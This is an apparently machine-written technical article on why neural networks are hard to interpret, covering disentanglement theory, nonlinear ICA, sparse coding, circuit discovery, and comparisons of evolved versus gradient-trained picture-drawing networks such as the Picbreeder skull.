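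Their proof transforms each cause into a Gaussian variable, rotates the result and then reverses the transformation. Suppose size and brightness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a disc has size 0.84 and brightness 0.50. On the Gaussian scale, these values are 1 and 0. Rotating them gives 0.71 and −0.71, and reversing the transformation gives a code of 0.76 and 0.24. A disc with size 0.50 and the same brightness has a code of 0.50 and 0.50, so changing only the size changes both numbers in the code.

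A method that uses only the pictures cannot determine which set of variables produced them. Locatello and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to learn a disentangled code, in which each unit tracks one cause, from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. The model has to favour some codes over others, and those codes have to be the right ones for the kind of data it is given.

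The theorem doesn't rule out that ordinary methods already contain suitable assumptions, so Locatello and colleagues tested six of them. All six were versions of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few random numbers, reconstructs the image from them, and is penalised if the numbers stray from independent Gaussians. Each method encourages disentanglement in its own way. They trained each method at six penalty strengths on seven sets of images with known causes, and repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, producing over 12,000 models. All the models used the same architecture and optimiser.

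The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed, and a lucky run with a bad setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels didn't reliably identify the good runs. Choosing settings on one labelled data set and using them on another also helped little. When the same disentanglement metric was used on both, the chosen model did at least as well as a randomly picked one 59.3% of the time.

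Locatello and colleagues also tested whether classifiers built on better disentangled codes needed fewer labelled examples, and found no reliable benefit. The disentangled models therefore had no clear practical advantage that might have led training to favour them. However, the models were mostly poorly disentangled, so this result is weak evidence about how useful a well disentangled code would be. A larger version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covered over 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same main conclusions.

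### Extra information that fixes the axes

Most networks learn from more than unlabelled, unordered examples. Suppose the discs come in two batches, and in the second the variance of size is 4 while that of brightness is still 1. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ in that batch is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. If we require the units of the code to be independent within each batch, the 45-degree rotation fails, and so does every other rotation except quarter turns, which only swap the causes or change their signs.

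The batch label is an auxiliary variable, something observed alongside the data that changes how the causes vary. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) proved that such variables can make the causes identifiable even after nonlinear mixing. The method trains a classifier to distinguish observations paired with their own auxiliary values from observations paired with shuffled ones. To do this well, the classifier must learn how the auxiliary variable affects the observation. If the causes are independent given the auxiliary variable, and it affects them in sufficiently varied ways, the method recovers them up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

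Changes over time can also distinguish the readable code from the rotated one, and the first proofs for nonlinear ICA used them. Suppose size changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one moment to the next, and brightness changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. The rotated variables are independent at any one moment, but the covariance between u₁ now and u₂ a moment ago is (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4, so only the readable code keeps its variables independent over time.

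Khemakhem and colleagues added auxiliary variables to the variational autoencoder in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019). Their proof concerns the model of the data and holds for any method of estimating it, so it does not favor any learning rule. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the guarantees of both approaches hold only as the number of examples goes to infinity, and do not indicate how many are enough.

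Sparsity is a third source of information. If size and brightness are usually zero and rarely nonzero together, most data points lie on one of the two axes, forming a cross. A code aligned with the cross needs one active unit for most points, whereas a rotated code needs two.

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2026) combines this idea with an identifiability theorem for classifiers from *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024). The theorem assumes that the examples of each class cluster together in the space of causes. A network that reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss then represents the causes up to a linear map. This explains why features might appear as directions even in a highly nonlinear network, but the linear map can still mix every cause into every neuron. Sparse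 coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs, is meant to undo the mixing. In theory, it recovers the causes up to order and scale if the layer has roughly the k·log(d/k) neurons mentioned earlier, where k of the d features are active.

Guo and colleagues note that the width at which their toy model starts to represent every feature grows in the same way. A network wide enough to benefit from representing all its features may therefore be about wide enough for someone to recover them.

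The framework's steps are not yet fully consistent with each other. Its preprint, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), acknowledges that the theorem assumes as many neurons as causes, while sparse coding is meant for networks with fewer. It also gives an example of how little fit has to do with readability. In 2012 Murphy and colleagues compared two codes for the same word statistics, an ordinary compressed code and a sparse one. Both predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well. But when people had to find an unrelated word mixed in with the words a unit responded to, precision was 46% for the ordinary code and 92% for the sparse one.

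In practice, SAEs may not find the answer that the theory allows. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed a simplified SAE and found that it generally recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two share a neuron with opposite signs, so the neurons' values are 0.5 and 0.2, the difference between 1.0 and 0.8. The SAE's estimates of the three features are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

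### Several circuits for one network

Even if researchers agreed on the features, they could disagree about the computation. They often explain a behaviour by a circuit, a small part of the network whose components together produce it, but other kinds of explanation are possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, mentions work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks as machines moving between a finite number of states.

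A small hand-built network shows how two circuits can compete. It should output 1 if exactly one of two on-off inputs, a and b, is on. It has four hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

h₃ = ReLU(a + b), h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

Both h₁ + h₂ and h₃ − 2h₄ equal the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose the network averages the two sums and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.25. If we delete h₃ and h₄, the average is 0.5 or 0, and every answer is still right. The same is true if we delete h₁ and h₂ instead. The network therefore contains two circuits that share no units, and either is enough to produce the same behaviour. The circuit made of h₁ and h₂ checks for "a without b" and "b without a", while the one made of h₃ and h₄ counts the active inputs and cancels the count when it reaches two.

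The correct explanation of this network includes both circuits, but the correct explanation of a trained network is less certain. Exhaustive searches of small networks trained on logic functions have found several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour and several logical interpretations of a single circuit. They have also found different algorithms that perfectly pass the same causal test, which swaps internal activity between two inputs and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Even a single algorithm could match several subspaces of the same network equally well.

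How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Either circuit in the hand-built network is enough to predict the outputs. But the two circuits imply different results when someone damages or edits a unit, so a person who wants to control the network needs to know about both.

The problem also appears in large language models. Different ways of analysing a model can give distinct circuits for the same behaviour, which *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes work in which merely paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the discovered circuit. That instability could come from noise in the discovery method or from real alternatives within the network, so it does not show how many good circuits a language model contains.

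### The cost of finding a circuit

A layer of 100 units has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, too many to test. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) shows that for many natural questions about circuits, a cleverer search cannot avoid this problem in the worst case. For example, finding the smallest set of units that reproduces the network's output on a given input is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size. Several of these problems remain hard in shallow networks, and some are hard even to approximate.

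Less ambitious problems can be easy, such as finding a working circuit with at least one unit it cannot do without. Suppose we list the units in any order and remove them one at a time from the end. The full list works and we can assume the empty list does not, so at some point removing a unit must break the circuit. We can find such a point by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range, which takes only ten tests for 1,024 units. The circuit just before that point works and needs its last unit, though it may also contain many superfluous units.

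The hardness results apply to networks with arbitrary weights, whatever method produced them. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks may have a more convenient structure than the worst case. A learning rule that reliably produced such structure could make circuits much easier to find without contradicting the theorems.

### What a learning rule could still choose

Under every learning rule, different codes can fit the data equally well, so something other than fit must determine which one a training run produces. For plain gradient descent on a pair of linear layers, the starting weights determine this. If we rotate the hidden units of the starting network, every gradient step rotates in the same way, and training ends with a rotated copy of the original solution. With Gaussian starting weights, all of these rotations are equally likely, and gradient descent favours no particular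 axes.

Replacing gradient descent with evolution does not necessarily help. If each mutation adds Gaussian noise to all the weights, evolution has the same rotational symmetry as plain gradient descent. Mutating one weight at a time breaks the symmetry, as does Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each weight separately. Such rules could favour the neuron axes, but it doesn't follow that the resulting code would be easier to read.

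The disentanglement theorem limits what such a preference can achieve. A learning rule might reach the same code from every random seed, which would remove the ambiguity. But with only unlabelled data, that code will match the true causes only if the rule's preference happens to suit them. Labels, time and sparsity add information about the causes, which any learning rule could use if the objective takes it into account. The rule has more direct control over duplicate circuits, because one that built fewer redundant pathways would leave fewer to choose between.

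Favoring readable axes need not reduce accuracy in a layer with enough units, because the readable code and its rotations fit the data equally well. It would reduce accuracy in a narrow layer with many sparse features, by the capacity argument.

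## Evolved and gradient-trained networks that draw the same picture

If readable and unreadable codes can fit the same data equally well, two training procedures could produce one of each. Kumar and colleagues seem to present such a pair in two networks of the same shape that draw the same picture of a skull. People bred the first by evolution, without setting out to make a skull, and gradient descent trained the second to copy the picture. Only the first network is orderly inside. This is the most direct evidence that the way a network learns affects how readable it is. But the two procedures differed in more than the learning rule, and other experiments help show which difference matters.

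### Networks that draw pictures

The skull networks are compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs). A CPPN draws a single picture, pixel by pixel. For each pixel, it takes the coordinates x and y (each between −1 and 1), the distance d from the centre and a constant, and outputs the hue, saturation and brightness. Neurons in the same CPPN can have different activation functions, including sines, which produce repeating patterns, and the bell-shaped Gaussian, which produces symmetric ones.

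The picture shows the network's output for every input. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can draw its activity as a picture and follow the computation neuron by neuron. Nobody can do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

Two CPPNs can draw much the same picture in different ways. Suppose the picture is a pair of bright vertical stripes at x = −0.4 and x = 0.4. One network first computes

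s = 2e^(−x²) − 1

which is the Gaussian function that Picbreeder's networks use. It has the same value at x and −x, and at both stripes that value is 0.70. A second neuron that is most active when s is near 0.70 draws both stripes. If we change 0.70 to 0.56, the stripes move out to −0.5 and 0.5 together. Another network has one neuron for the left stripe and another for the right. Changing a weight in this network can move one stripe and leave the other where it was, even though the original pictures looked the same.

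### Breeding pictures without a target

The evolved skull came from NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT), an algorithm that evolves a network's wiring as well as its weights. NEAT starts with very small networks. Random mutations then change weights or add neurons and connections, and the algorithm can also combine two parent networks. A new neuron that takes input from a symmetric one will often be symmetric too, so later additions can inherit regularities from earlier networks.

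Picbreeder was a website that let people steer this process. A user saw 15 pictures, each drawn by its own CPPN, and picked one or more as parents. The software mutated the parents to produce the next 15. Users could publish pictures they liked for others to continue breeding from. Individual users sometimes had a goal, but the site had no overall goal.

The skull appeared after 74 generations. Its ancestors included images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who chose them were not looking for a skull (Woolley and Stanley, 2011, *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*). Left–right symmetry arose between generations 20 and 36, and an image resembling a face appeared before any resembling a skull. The final network is small, with 23 neurons (including inputs and outputs) and 57 connections.

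### The same skull by gradient descent

Evolved wiring is irregular, with connections that skip several layers. Kumar and colleagues therefore converted the skull network into a standard layered one, in which every neuron can receive input from all the neurons in the previous layer. Where a connection skipped layers, they added neurons that pass its value along unchanged. The converted network performs the same computation as the original.

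Kumar and colleagues then took the same layered architecture, with the same mix of activation functions, gave it new random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull. Training ran for 100,000 steps and minimised the average squared error over all 65,536 pixels. They call this "conventional SGD", but every step used the whole picture, so random batches cannot explain the result. The copy looked the same as the original.

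The hidden neurons of the two networks produced very different pictures. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Different neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Only 24 of the evolved network's neuron pictures are new, and the rest are copies that the added neurons pass along. The gradient-trained network's pictures are irregular, often finely detailed patterns that do not become symmetric until the output layer.

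The evolved skull network therefore has close to a unified factored representation (UFR). It stores most of the information about the left and right sides once and uses it for both, and some features, such as the mouth, can change without affecting the others. The gradient-trained copy has a fractured entangled representation (FER). It draws the two sides with separate chains of computation, and changing one chain also disturbs other parts of the picture.

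Varying one weight at a time supports this description. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and another makes it wink. In the gradient-trained copy, all the weights produce meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues selected the examples that made each network look best, and also published the complete set.

They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder images, a butterfly and an apple. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit. In the gradient-trained network, a weight that changes the size of the fruit also alters the stem. They judged all of this by eye, without a numerical measure of fracture, and three well-known images are a small, nonrandom sample. But they cite a 2018 study by Huizinga and colleagues, which found that separate controls like the one for the stem were common in Picbreeder's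 networks.

### What the comparison rules out

Networks with only ReLU units were also disorderly, so unusual activation functions are not the cause. Their neuron pictures contained recognisable skull shapes covered in fine artefacts that cancelled out by the output layer.

Alternatively, the copy might have an orderly code that is rotated away from the neuron axes, like the code for the discs. Kumar and colleagues looked for such a code with principal component analysis, which replaces the neuron axes with the directions along which the activations vary most. The resulting pictures were slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than the evolved network's.

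The researchers also swept random directions instead of single weights, which is equivalent to rotating a layer at random and then sweeping one of its new weights. The evolved skull stayed symmetric, and the gradient-trained copy still broke up. This is a good test of symmetry, because any mixture of symmetric neurons is also symmetric. It is a weaker test of whether the eyes and mouth have separate controls, since a random direction will usually affect both.

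A shortage of neurons cannot explain the difference either. The evolved solution fits into the same architecture that gradient descent used, so the gradient-trained network had enough neurons for an orderly representation. The complexity of the task cannot explain it, because both networks draw the same picture.

Several other differences remain. Evolution started with a few connections and added more, whereas gradient descent started with a full set. When Kumar and colleagues tried gradient descent on the evolved wiring as it was before conversion, all three runs got stuck and failed to draw the skull. Evolution also had no target, and people chose which networks became parents.

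The random starting weights may matter as well. Suppose the target is perfectly symmetric and every weight on the input x starts at zero. The network's output then depends only on y, d and the constant, so every neuron in it is symmetric. It could still draw any symmetric picture in principle, because y and d together determine a pixel's distance from the vertical axis. Gradient training would leave the weights on x at zero. The slope of the error for each of these weights is a sum over pixels of the error at the pixel, times a factor from the later layers, times x. The error and the factor are equal at x and −x, but x changes sign, so the terms from the two sides of the picture cancel.

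Plain gradient descent would therefore keep this network symmetric throughout training. The cancellation would not be exact for the real skull, which is slightly lopsided, and Kumar and colleagues did not try a symmetric start. From a random start, each neuron in the first layer gives some weight to x, and the error depends only on the final picture, so nothing forces the hidden neurons to become symmetric. The calculation suggests that gradient descent fails to create internal symmetry rather than destroying it.

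Human selection probably helped the evolved network in two ways. People find symmetry attractive, as Kumar and colleagues point out, so Picbreeder's users tended to favour it early. Users also chose among pictures made by random mutations, which change a network's weights much as a sweep does. A network whose picture degraded badly when its weights changed would have had few attractive offspring. The skull's ancestors went through dozens of rounds of selection that favoured graceful changes, and nothing in the gradient training did the same. A fairer control would add random noise to the weights during gradient training, so that the network also had to draw a good skull when its weights changed.

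### Evolution with a target

Woolley and Stanley had already tested the effect of the target while keeping the evolutionary algorithm fixed. They took six images that people had bred on Picbreeder and used the same NEAT software to search for each one automatically. The program scored each candidate by how closely its pixels, and the differences between neighbouring pixels, matched those of the target. Each generation had 150 networks, and each image had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations.

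| Target | Runs that reached it, out of 20 | Functions: new (original) | Connections: new (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 19.5 (6) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 | 20.3 (7) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 | 18 (10) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 | none (9) | none (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 | none (25) | none (75) |
| Skull | 0 | none (23) | none (57) |

When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right wiring for the simplest image and let evolution adjust only its five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, so the scoring was not obviously at fault. The search also had plenty of time. A full run examined 4.5 million candidates, compared with only 1,110 in 74 generations of 15 pictures.

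Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that the target rewards the wrong intermediate steps. The eye image originally took 12 generations to evolve, and for about the first seven it looked nothing like an eye. A search that scores resemblance would have discarded those ancestors. The one run that reached the eye took 4,840 generations and passed through pictures that increasingly resembled it. Woolley and Stanley argue that such a search improves the picture piece by piece, adding a little new structure each time, and so produces "a hodgepodge of functions".

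The failures are strong evidence that a fixed target makes this kind of evolution worse at finding pictures. They don't show that a fixed target makes any given picture harder to find than it was on Picbreeder, because Picbreeder's users never had to produce a skull in particular. Woolley and Stanley say that even people find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again on purpose.

The evidence about internal structure is weaker. Woolley and Stanley measured the size of the networks, which is only a rough sign of fracture. The simplest image came from Picbreeder's first generation, so its network had no time to grow. The best networks they pictured had between 16 and 25 functions whether the target was the simplest image or the skull, so the automated search may have tended towards networks of about that size regardless of the target.

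Together, the two studies cover three of the four combinations of learning rule and objective:

| | Fixed target picture | No fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution with NEAT | Oversized networks for simple pictures, and no skull | Orderly skull network |
| Gradient descent | Disorderly skull network | No established method |

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the objective and the training path, more than the learning rule, make representations hard to interpret. They think the order of learning is crucial. The evolved network produced symmetric images before it produced a skull, so the skull's features developed on a symmetric base. Gradient descent instead fitted the finished picture directly, both sides at once.

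That is plausible, but the table's first column has no evolved skull. Evolution never reached the skull, so we don't know whether a network that evolved towards it would be as disorderly as the gradient-trained copy.

### Gradient descent with different wiring and depth

Much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Stanley co-invented NEAT, introduced CPPNs, helped build Picbreeder and co-wrote both studies. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shares no authors with either study. Its experiments kept gradient descent and the fixed target but changed the architecture.

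They first kept the evolved wiring in its layered form and trained new weights with Adam. With suitable settings, some hidden neurons became symmetric, but the result was fragile and never matched the original. So the evolved wiring accounts for part of the order, even with a different learning rule.

Next they tried to find good wiring without evolution. Their method, similarity-based pruning, trains a dense network and compares the activity pictures of the neurons in each layer. When two neurons are alike, it removes one at random, then retrains the network and repeats the process. The threshold for being alike is low. In a layer with 20 active neurons, a similarity just over 0.05 is enough, where 1 means identical. The skull network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons showed clearer shapes and more symmetry.

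To measure the improvement, Do and colleagues added a fixed amount to each nonzero weight, one at a time, and showed the resulting picture to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text. Their score is the share of weights that pass the model's test. Three standard pruning methods (Lottery Ticket, Wanda and LLM-Pruner) scored 0 for the skull, the butterfly and the apple, even though they left about as many weights. The improvement therefore depended on which weights remained, not just on how many were removed.

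Similarity pruning did better, and its scores rose with the quality of the optimiser. The lowest scores, apparently from networks trained with Adam, were 0.05 for the skull and 0.07 for both the butterfly and the apple. Do and colleagues also used Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of the different directions in each weight update. Networks trained with Muon apparently scored 0.12, 0.21 and 0.21, in the same order, and those trained with a more exact version of it scored 0.18, 0.28 and 0.24. The reference scores of 0.63, 0.86 and 0.57 appear to come from the original Picbreeder networks. If so, the best gradient-trained networks scored roughly a third as high as the evolved ones.

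Muon also fitted the pictures more accurately than Adam, so its tidier networks had not simply learned less. The gap between the optimisers suggests that details of the learning rule matter when the wiring and the target stay the same.

The scores should be read with caution because Do and colleagues describe the judge's task in two ways. In the main text, they count a weight as a success if the altered picture still shows the same object, but in the prompt they print, they ask the judge whether there is a meaningful change. A skull whose mouth has opened meets both criteria. A skull that has barely changed meets only the first, and one that has turned into a different object meets only the second. They found that the scores agreed with their own visual impression of the networks, which makes the ranking more credible than the exact numbers.

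The network's structure was surprisingly sensitive to depth. The skull network was most orderly with 12 layers, and the structure disappeared with 11 or 13 under the same pruning and training settings. The best depth also differed between pictures. If one extra layer can remove the structure, a designer could not easily choose good wiring in advance for a large model.

Do and colleagues offer a theory of why the right size matters. They estimate what fraction of the weight settings that fit a target have an orderly structure, and predict that this fraction shrinks quickly as a network grows wider or deeper than necessary. In a small test with three stripe patterns, plain gradient descent, Adam and Muon all did best at the same size, six neurons wide and two layers deep. The theory is less convincing as an explanation of how training finds these solutions. They argue that nearly every solution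 at the best size must be orderly, but they also calculate that only 0.26% of solutions at that size are orderly for a target with three parts.

All these networks are tiny, and each draws one picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models are fractured too, but they wonder whether a network trained on many skulls would learn a single encoding of symmetry and use it for all of them. Do and colleagues trained one network on the skull, the butterfly and the apple together, and similarity pruning no longer produced any visible structure. This result is discouraging for larger models, though three unrelated objects have less in common than many skulls would.

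### Gradient descent with a learned regulariser

Another approach keeps the architecture and adds a reward for orderly neurons to the objective. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) does this with a second network called a unified factored organizer (UFO). Its co-authors include Lehman and Stanley, who worked on the original skull study.

The UFO is an autoencoder. In one version it takes the activity of a single neuron at all 65,536 pixels, squeezes it into two numbers and tries to reconstruct it. Irregular pictures are hard to reconstruct from so little information. The main network minimises

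L = L_task + λ·L_aux

where L_task is the error in the butterfly it draws, L_aux is the UFO's reconstruction error, and λ sets the balance between them. A term like L_aux, which favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, is called a regulariser. The UFO trains at the same time, but only on the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might learn to reproduce the irregular patterns instead of pushing the main network to remove them.

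Ordinary gradient descent again produced a disorderly network for the butterfly. In successful runs with a UFO, more of the hidden neurons were symmetric, and several showed clear features of the butterfly. Another version, which compresses the activity of a whole layer at one pixel, produced many neurons that emphasised the butterfly's main shape. The quality varied with the random seed, and both regularised networks shown drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the unregularised one.

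The learning rule, architecture and target picture were the same with and without the UFO, so gradient descent can produce more orderly networks when the objective rewards them. The improvement is only partial, since the single-neuron version produced many regular but redundant neurons and its code was not fully unified. As with the skull, the evidence is visual.

Sheppard and colleagues tested UFO numerically on grokking, in which a network first learns its training examples and only much later succeeds on new ones. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where answers wrap around after 96, using half of the 9,312 possible problems. With weight decay alone (a standard method that steadily shrinks the weights), the network took a median of 98,000 steps over eight seeds to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Adding the best of four kinds of UFO cut the median to 8,000 steps,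 about 12 times fewer. The other three kinds sped up learning by about 2 to 7.5 times.

Some of the benefit may come from compression alone, because autoencoders with fixed random weights also gave speed-ups of 2.4 and 3 times in two of the four settings. The counts also leave out the UFO's extra computation. More importantly for interpretability, grokking sooner does not show that a network is easier to read. The result suggests that pressure towards regular activations can help a network generalise, which would give even developers who care only about performance a reason to apply it.

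The UFO experiment also complicates the idea that a network must develop along a winding path, with no target, to become orderly. Sheppard and colleagues think the UFO changes the path by pulling training away from the most direct route. But it does this by adding a term to the objective, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the new path from the effect of the new objective.

### Picbreeder with AI selectors

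Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, including Kumar, replaced Picbreeder's human users with vision-language models in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026). In each session, an AI user saw 15 pictures at a time, chose parents for 20 generations and published one result, which others could then use as a starting point. Each experiment had 2,000 sessions.

The AI users produced recognisable objects, but by default they tended to publish many small variations on the same forms. On a measure of how varied the published pictures looked, they scored 0.614, against 0.681 for the human collection and 0.612 for random choices. Giving them 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665, though 10 to 20% of those collections consisted of noisy, psychedelic patterns.

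One of the experiments produced a network that drew a skull, though a less refined one than the human-made skull. When Earle and colleagues varied the network's weights, the picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, unlike that of the gradient-trained copy in the earlier study. But they found no weight that neatly controlled the mouth or made the skull wink.

This suggests that graceful changes do not depend on people choosing the parents, while the separate controls might. However, the evidence comes from only one network, and the AI users had picked up some human taste from the human pictures and text they learned from. They also had something of a goal, because their instructions told them to evolve images "that resemble familiar real-world objects". Earle and colleagues also compared their AI-bred skull with a gradient-trained copy of a different skull. A copy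 of the AI-bred skull, trained by gradient descent in the same architecture, would make a better comparison.

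## Networks found by evolution, by random sampling or with no training

The skull experiments changed both the learning rule and the objective, because Picbreeder had no target picture. Other experiments keep an ordinary task but find the weights without gradients, either by evolving them or by drawing them at random until a network fits the data. Researchers have also studied untrained transformers. If gradient descent were the main reason networks are hard to interpret, all of these networks should be noticeably easier to interpret.

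### How evolution changes weights

A genetic algorithm works on a population of networks. In each generation it scores every network on the task, picks the best as parents, and makes children by copying the parents' weights with small random changes. Some versions also mix the weights of two parents. The children form the next generation.

An evolution strategy keeps a single set of weights, θ, and tries many small changes to it at once. Each step draws N random vectors εᵢ from a bell curve, scores the network with weights θ + σεᵢ, and moves θ towards the changes that scored well:

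θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

Here σ sets the size of the trial changes, α sets the size of the step, and Zᵢ is how far trial i scored above or below the average, in standard deviations.

With many small trials, this comes close to following the gradient. If σ is small, a trial's score is about R(θ) + σ(g·ε), where R(θ) is the current score and g is its gradient. Multiplying each score by its ε and averaging over many trials cancels the R(θ) part, because the entries of ε average to zero. The other part averages to σg, because the entries are independent and have variance 1. Dividing by σ then gives an estimate of the gradient without calculating any derivatives.

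For example, the unit from the first section has a weight of 1, an input of 2 and a target output of 6. If the score is minus the squared error, raising the weight by 0.1 gives an output of 2.2 and a score of −14.44, while lowering it by 0.1 gives an output of 1.8 and a score of −17.64. Half the difference between the scores, divided by 0.1, is 16. Backpropagation finds a slope of −16 for the squared error, with the sign reversed because a higher score means a lower error.

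A genetic algorithm with small mutations behaves similarly. The best of ten mutants is the one that moved furthest downhill, on average by 1.54 times the mutation size. Its movement in every other direction is random. In a network with 10,000 weights, this sideways movement is about 100 times the mutation size, so the path is noisy, but on average it follows the gradient downhill. Replacing gradient descent with small-step evolution is therefore a smaller change than it may seem. NEAT, which also adds neurons and connections, differs much more from gradient descent.

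Larger trial changes also alter the objective. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that an evolution strategy improves the average score of all the networks around θ. They prove that its update converges to the ordinary gradient as the number of weights d grows, provided σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. With a larger σ, the method favours weights that still work after random changes. Picbreeder's users may have put similar pressure on the skull's ancestors.

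### One algorithm, three kinds of network

*The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) used the same evolutionary algorithm to evolve different kinds of system. In the task, an agent slides along the bottom of a grid 16 squares wide while a block falls diagonally towards it. The agent must catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. Its four sensors have a gap in the middle, so it has to move into position, watch for a few steps and remember what it saw.

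They evolved three kinds of controller for this agent. A recurrent neural network (RNN) receives part of its own output as input at the next time step. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an RNN with extra components for storing and erasing information. A Markov Brain is a set of logic gates that read and write on-off states. Its genome specifies the logic and the wiring. Each gate had at most four inputs and four outputs.

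For each kind of network, Hintze and colleagues evolved 400 populations of 100 agents for 10,000 generations. They compared only the agents with perfect scores, which came from 154 runs with Markov Brains, 130 with RNNs and 64 with LSTMs. All the compared networks therefore did the task equally well, which is one condition of a fair comparison.

They calculated how many bits of information each of ten hidden states held about the block's size, direction and location, beyond what the sensors showed at that moment. This kind of measure comes from *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012). The paper recommends it for cases where evolved representations are "epistemically opaque", so evolution alone evidently doesn't make a network easy to interpret.

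Hintze and colleagues used the bits to calculate a score for "smearedness". For each hidden state, they compared every pair of concepts and added up the smaller number of bits from each pair. If a state holds 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size, the smaller numbers are 0.2 for direction and location, 0.2 for direction and size, and 0.3 for location and size, so the state scores 0.7. A state that held information about only one concept would score zero. A similar score compares pairs of hidden states to measure how far each concept spreads over several of them.

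By both measures, Markov Brains smeared information least, LSTMs came next and RNNs smeared it most. The same kind of mutation and selection produced all three, so the learning rule cannot explain the difference. Hintze and colleagues suspect that the wiring is responsible. In an RNN or LSTM almost everything connects to everything else, whereas a Markov Brain's gates connect to only a few states, and those connections can evolve.

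The size of the gap is less certain. The scores add up bits, so a network that stores twice as much about every concept scores twice as high without being any worse organised. Markov Brains also differ from the other two in more than wiring, because they use on-off states instead of continuous values. They were the most robust to random sensor errors, but the claimed link between smearing and fragility is based on a line fitted to only three averages. Hintze and colleagues didn't train any networks by gradient descent, so the experiment can't show whether evolution made the RNNs more or less smeared than backpropagation would have.

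### Changing goals and costly connections

Evolution can also produce different structures in the same kind of network. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved logic circuits and small neural networks. With a fixed goal, the results usually lacked modules, which are groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Modular networks appeared when the goal kept switching between related problems.

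In one case the circuit had to report whether x differs from y and z also differs from w. The goal then changed to reporting whether the values differ in at least one pair, and later changed back. A circuit that checks each pair separately can adapt by changing only the last step, which combines the two answers. One that mixes the pairs together may need changes throughout, so it does badly after every switch.

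In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found that evolution also produced modular networks for a fixed goal if selection penalized connections. Selection for performance alone produced much less modular networks. These experiments changed what evolution rewarded but kept the basic method of mutation and selection. They suggest that the objective matters even without gradients, and they weaken the idea that evolution produces modular networks by default. Modularity is only part of what makes a network readable, though, because neurons inside a module can still each respond to several features.

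### The order of learning

Kumar and colleagues think that the order in which a network learns affects how fractured its representations become. If so, it matters whether networks learn in a different order under evolution than under gradient descent. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a 2026 eLife preprint, tests whether the order differs, using a small task about living things. Given "canary" and "can", for example, the network should output "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing".

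The experimenters trained the same architecture with gradient descent and with a genetic algorithm, and tracked the distances between the hidden-layer patterns for different items. With both methods, the network first separated broad categories, such as plants and animals, and only later separated narrower ones, such as birds and fish. For this task, the structure of the data seems to have determined this order. The result also fits the mathematics above, since a genetic algorithm with small mutations roughly follows the gradient.

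A procedure called evolutionary conditioning gave a different order, with networks separating broad and narrow categories at the same time. It trains each network briefly by gradient descent and then scores it, but the network's children inherit its weights from before that training, plus noise. This selects for how well networks learn rather than how well they already perform. The networks never learned the task during evolution, but after 4,000 generations, ordinary gradient training brought them up to standard in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for a network without this preparation.

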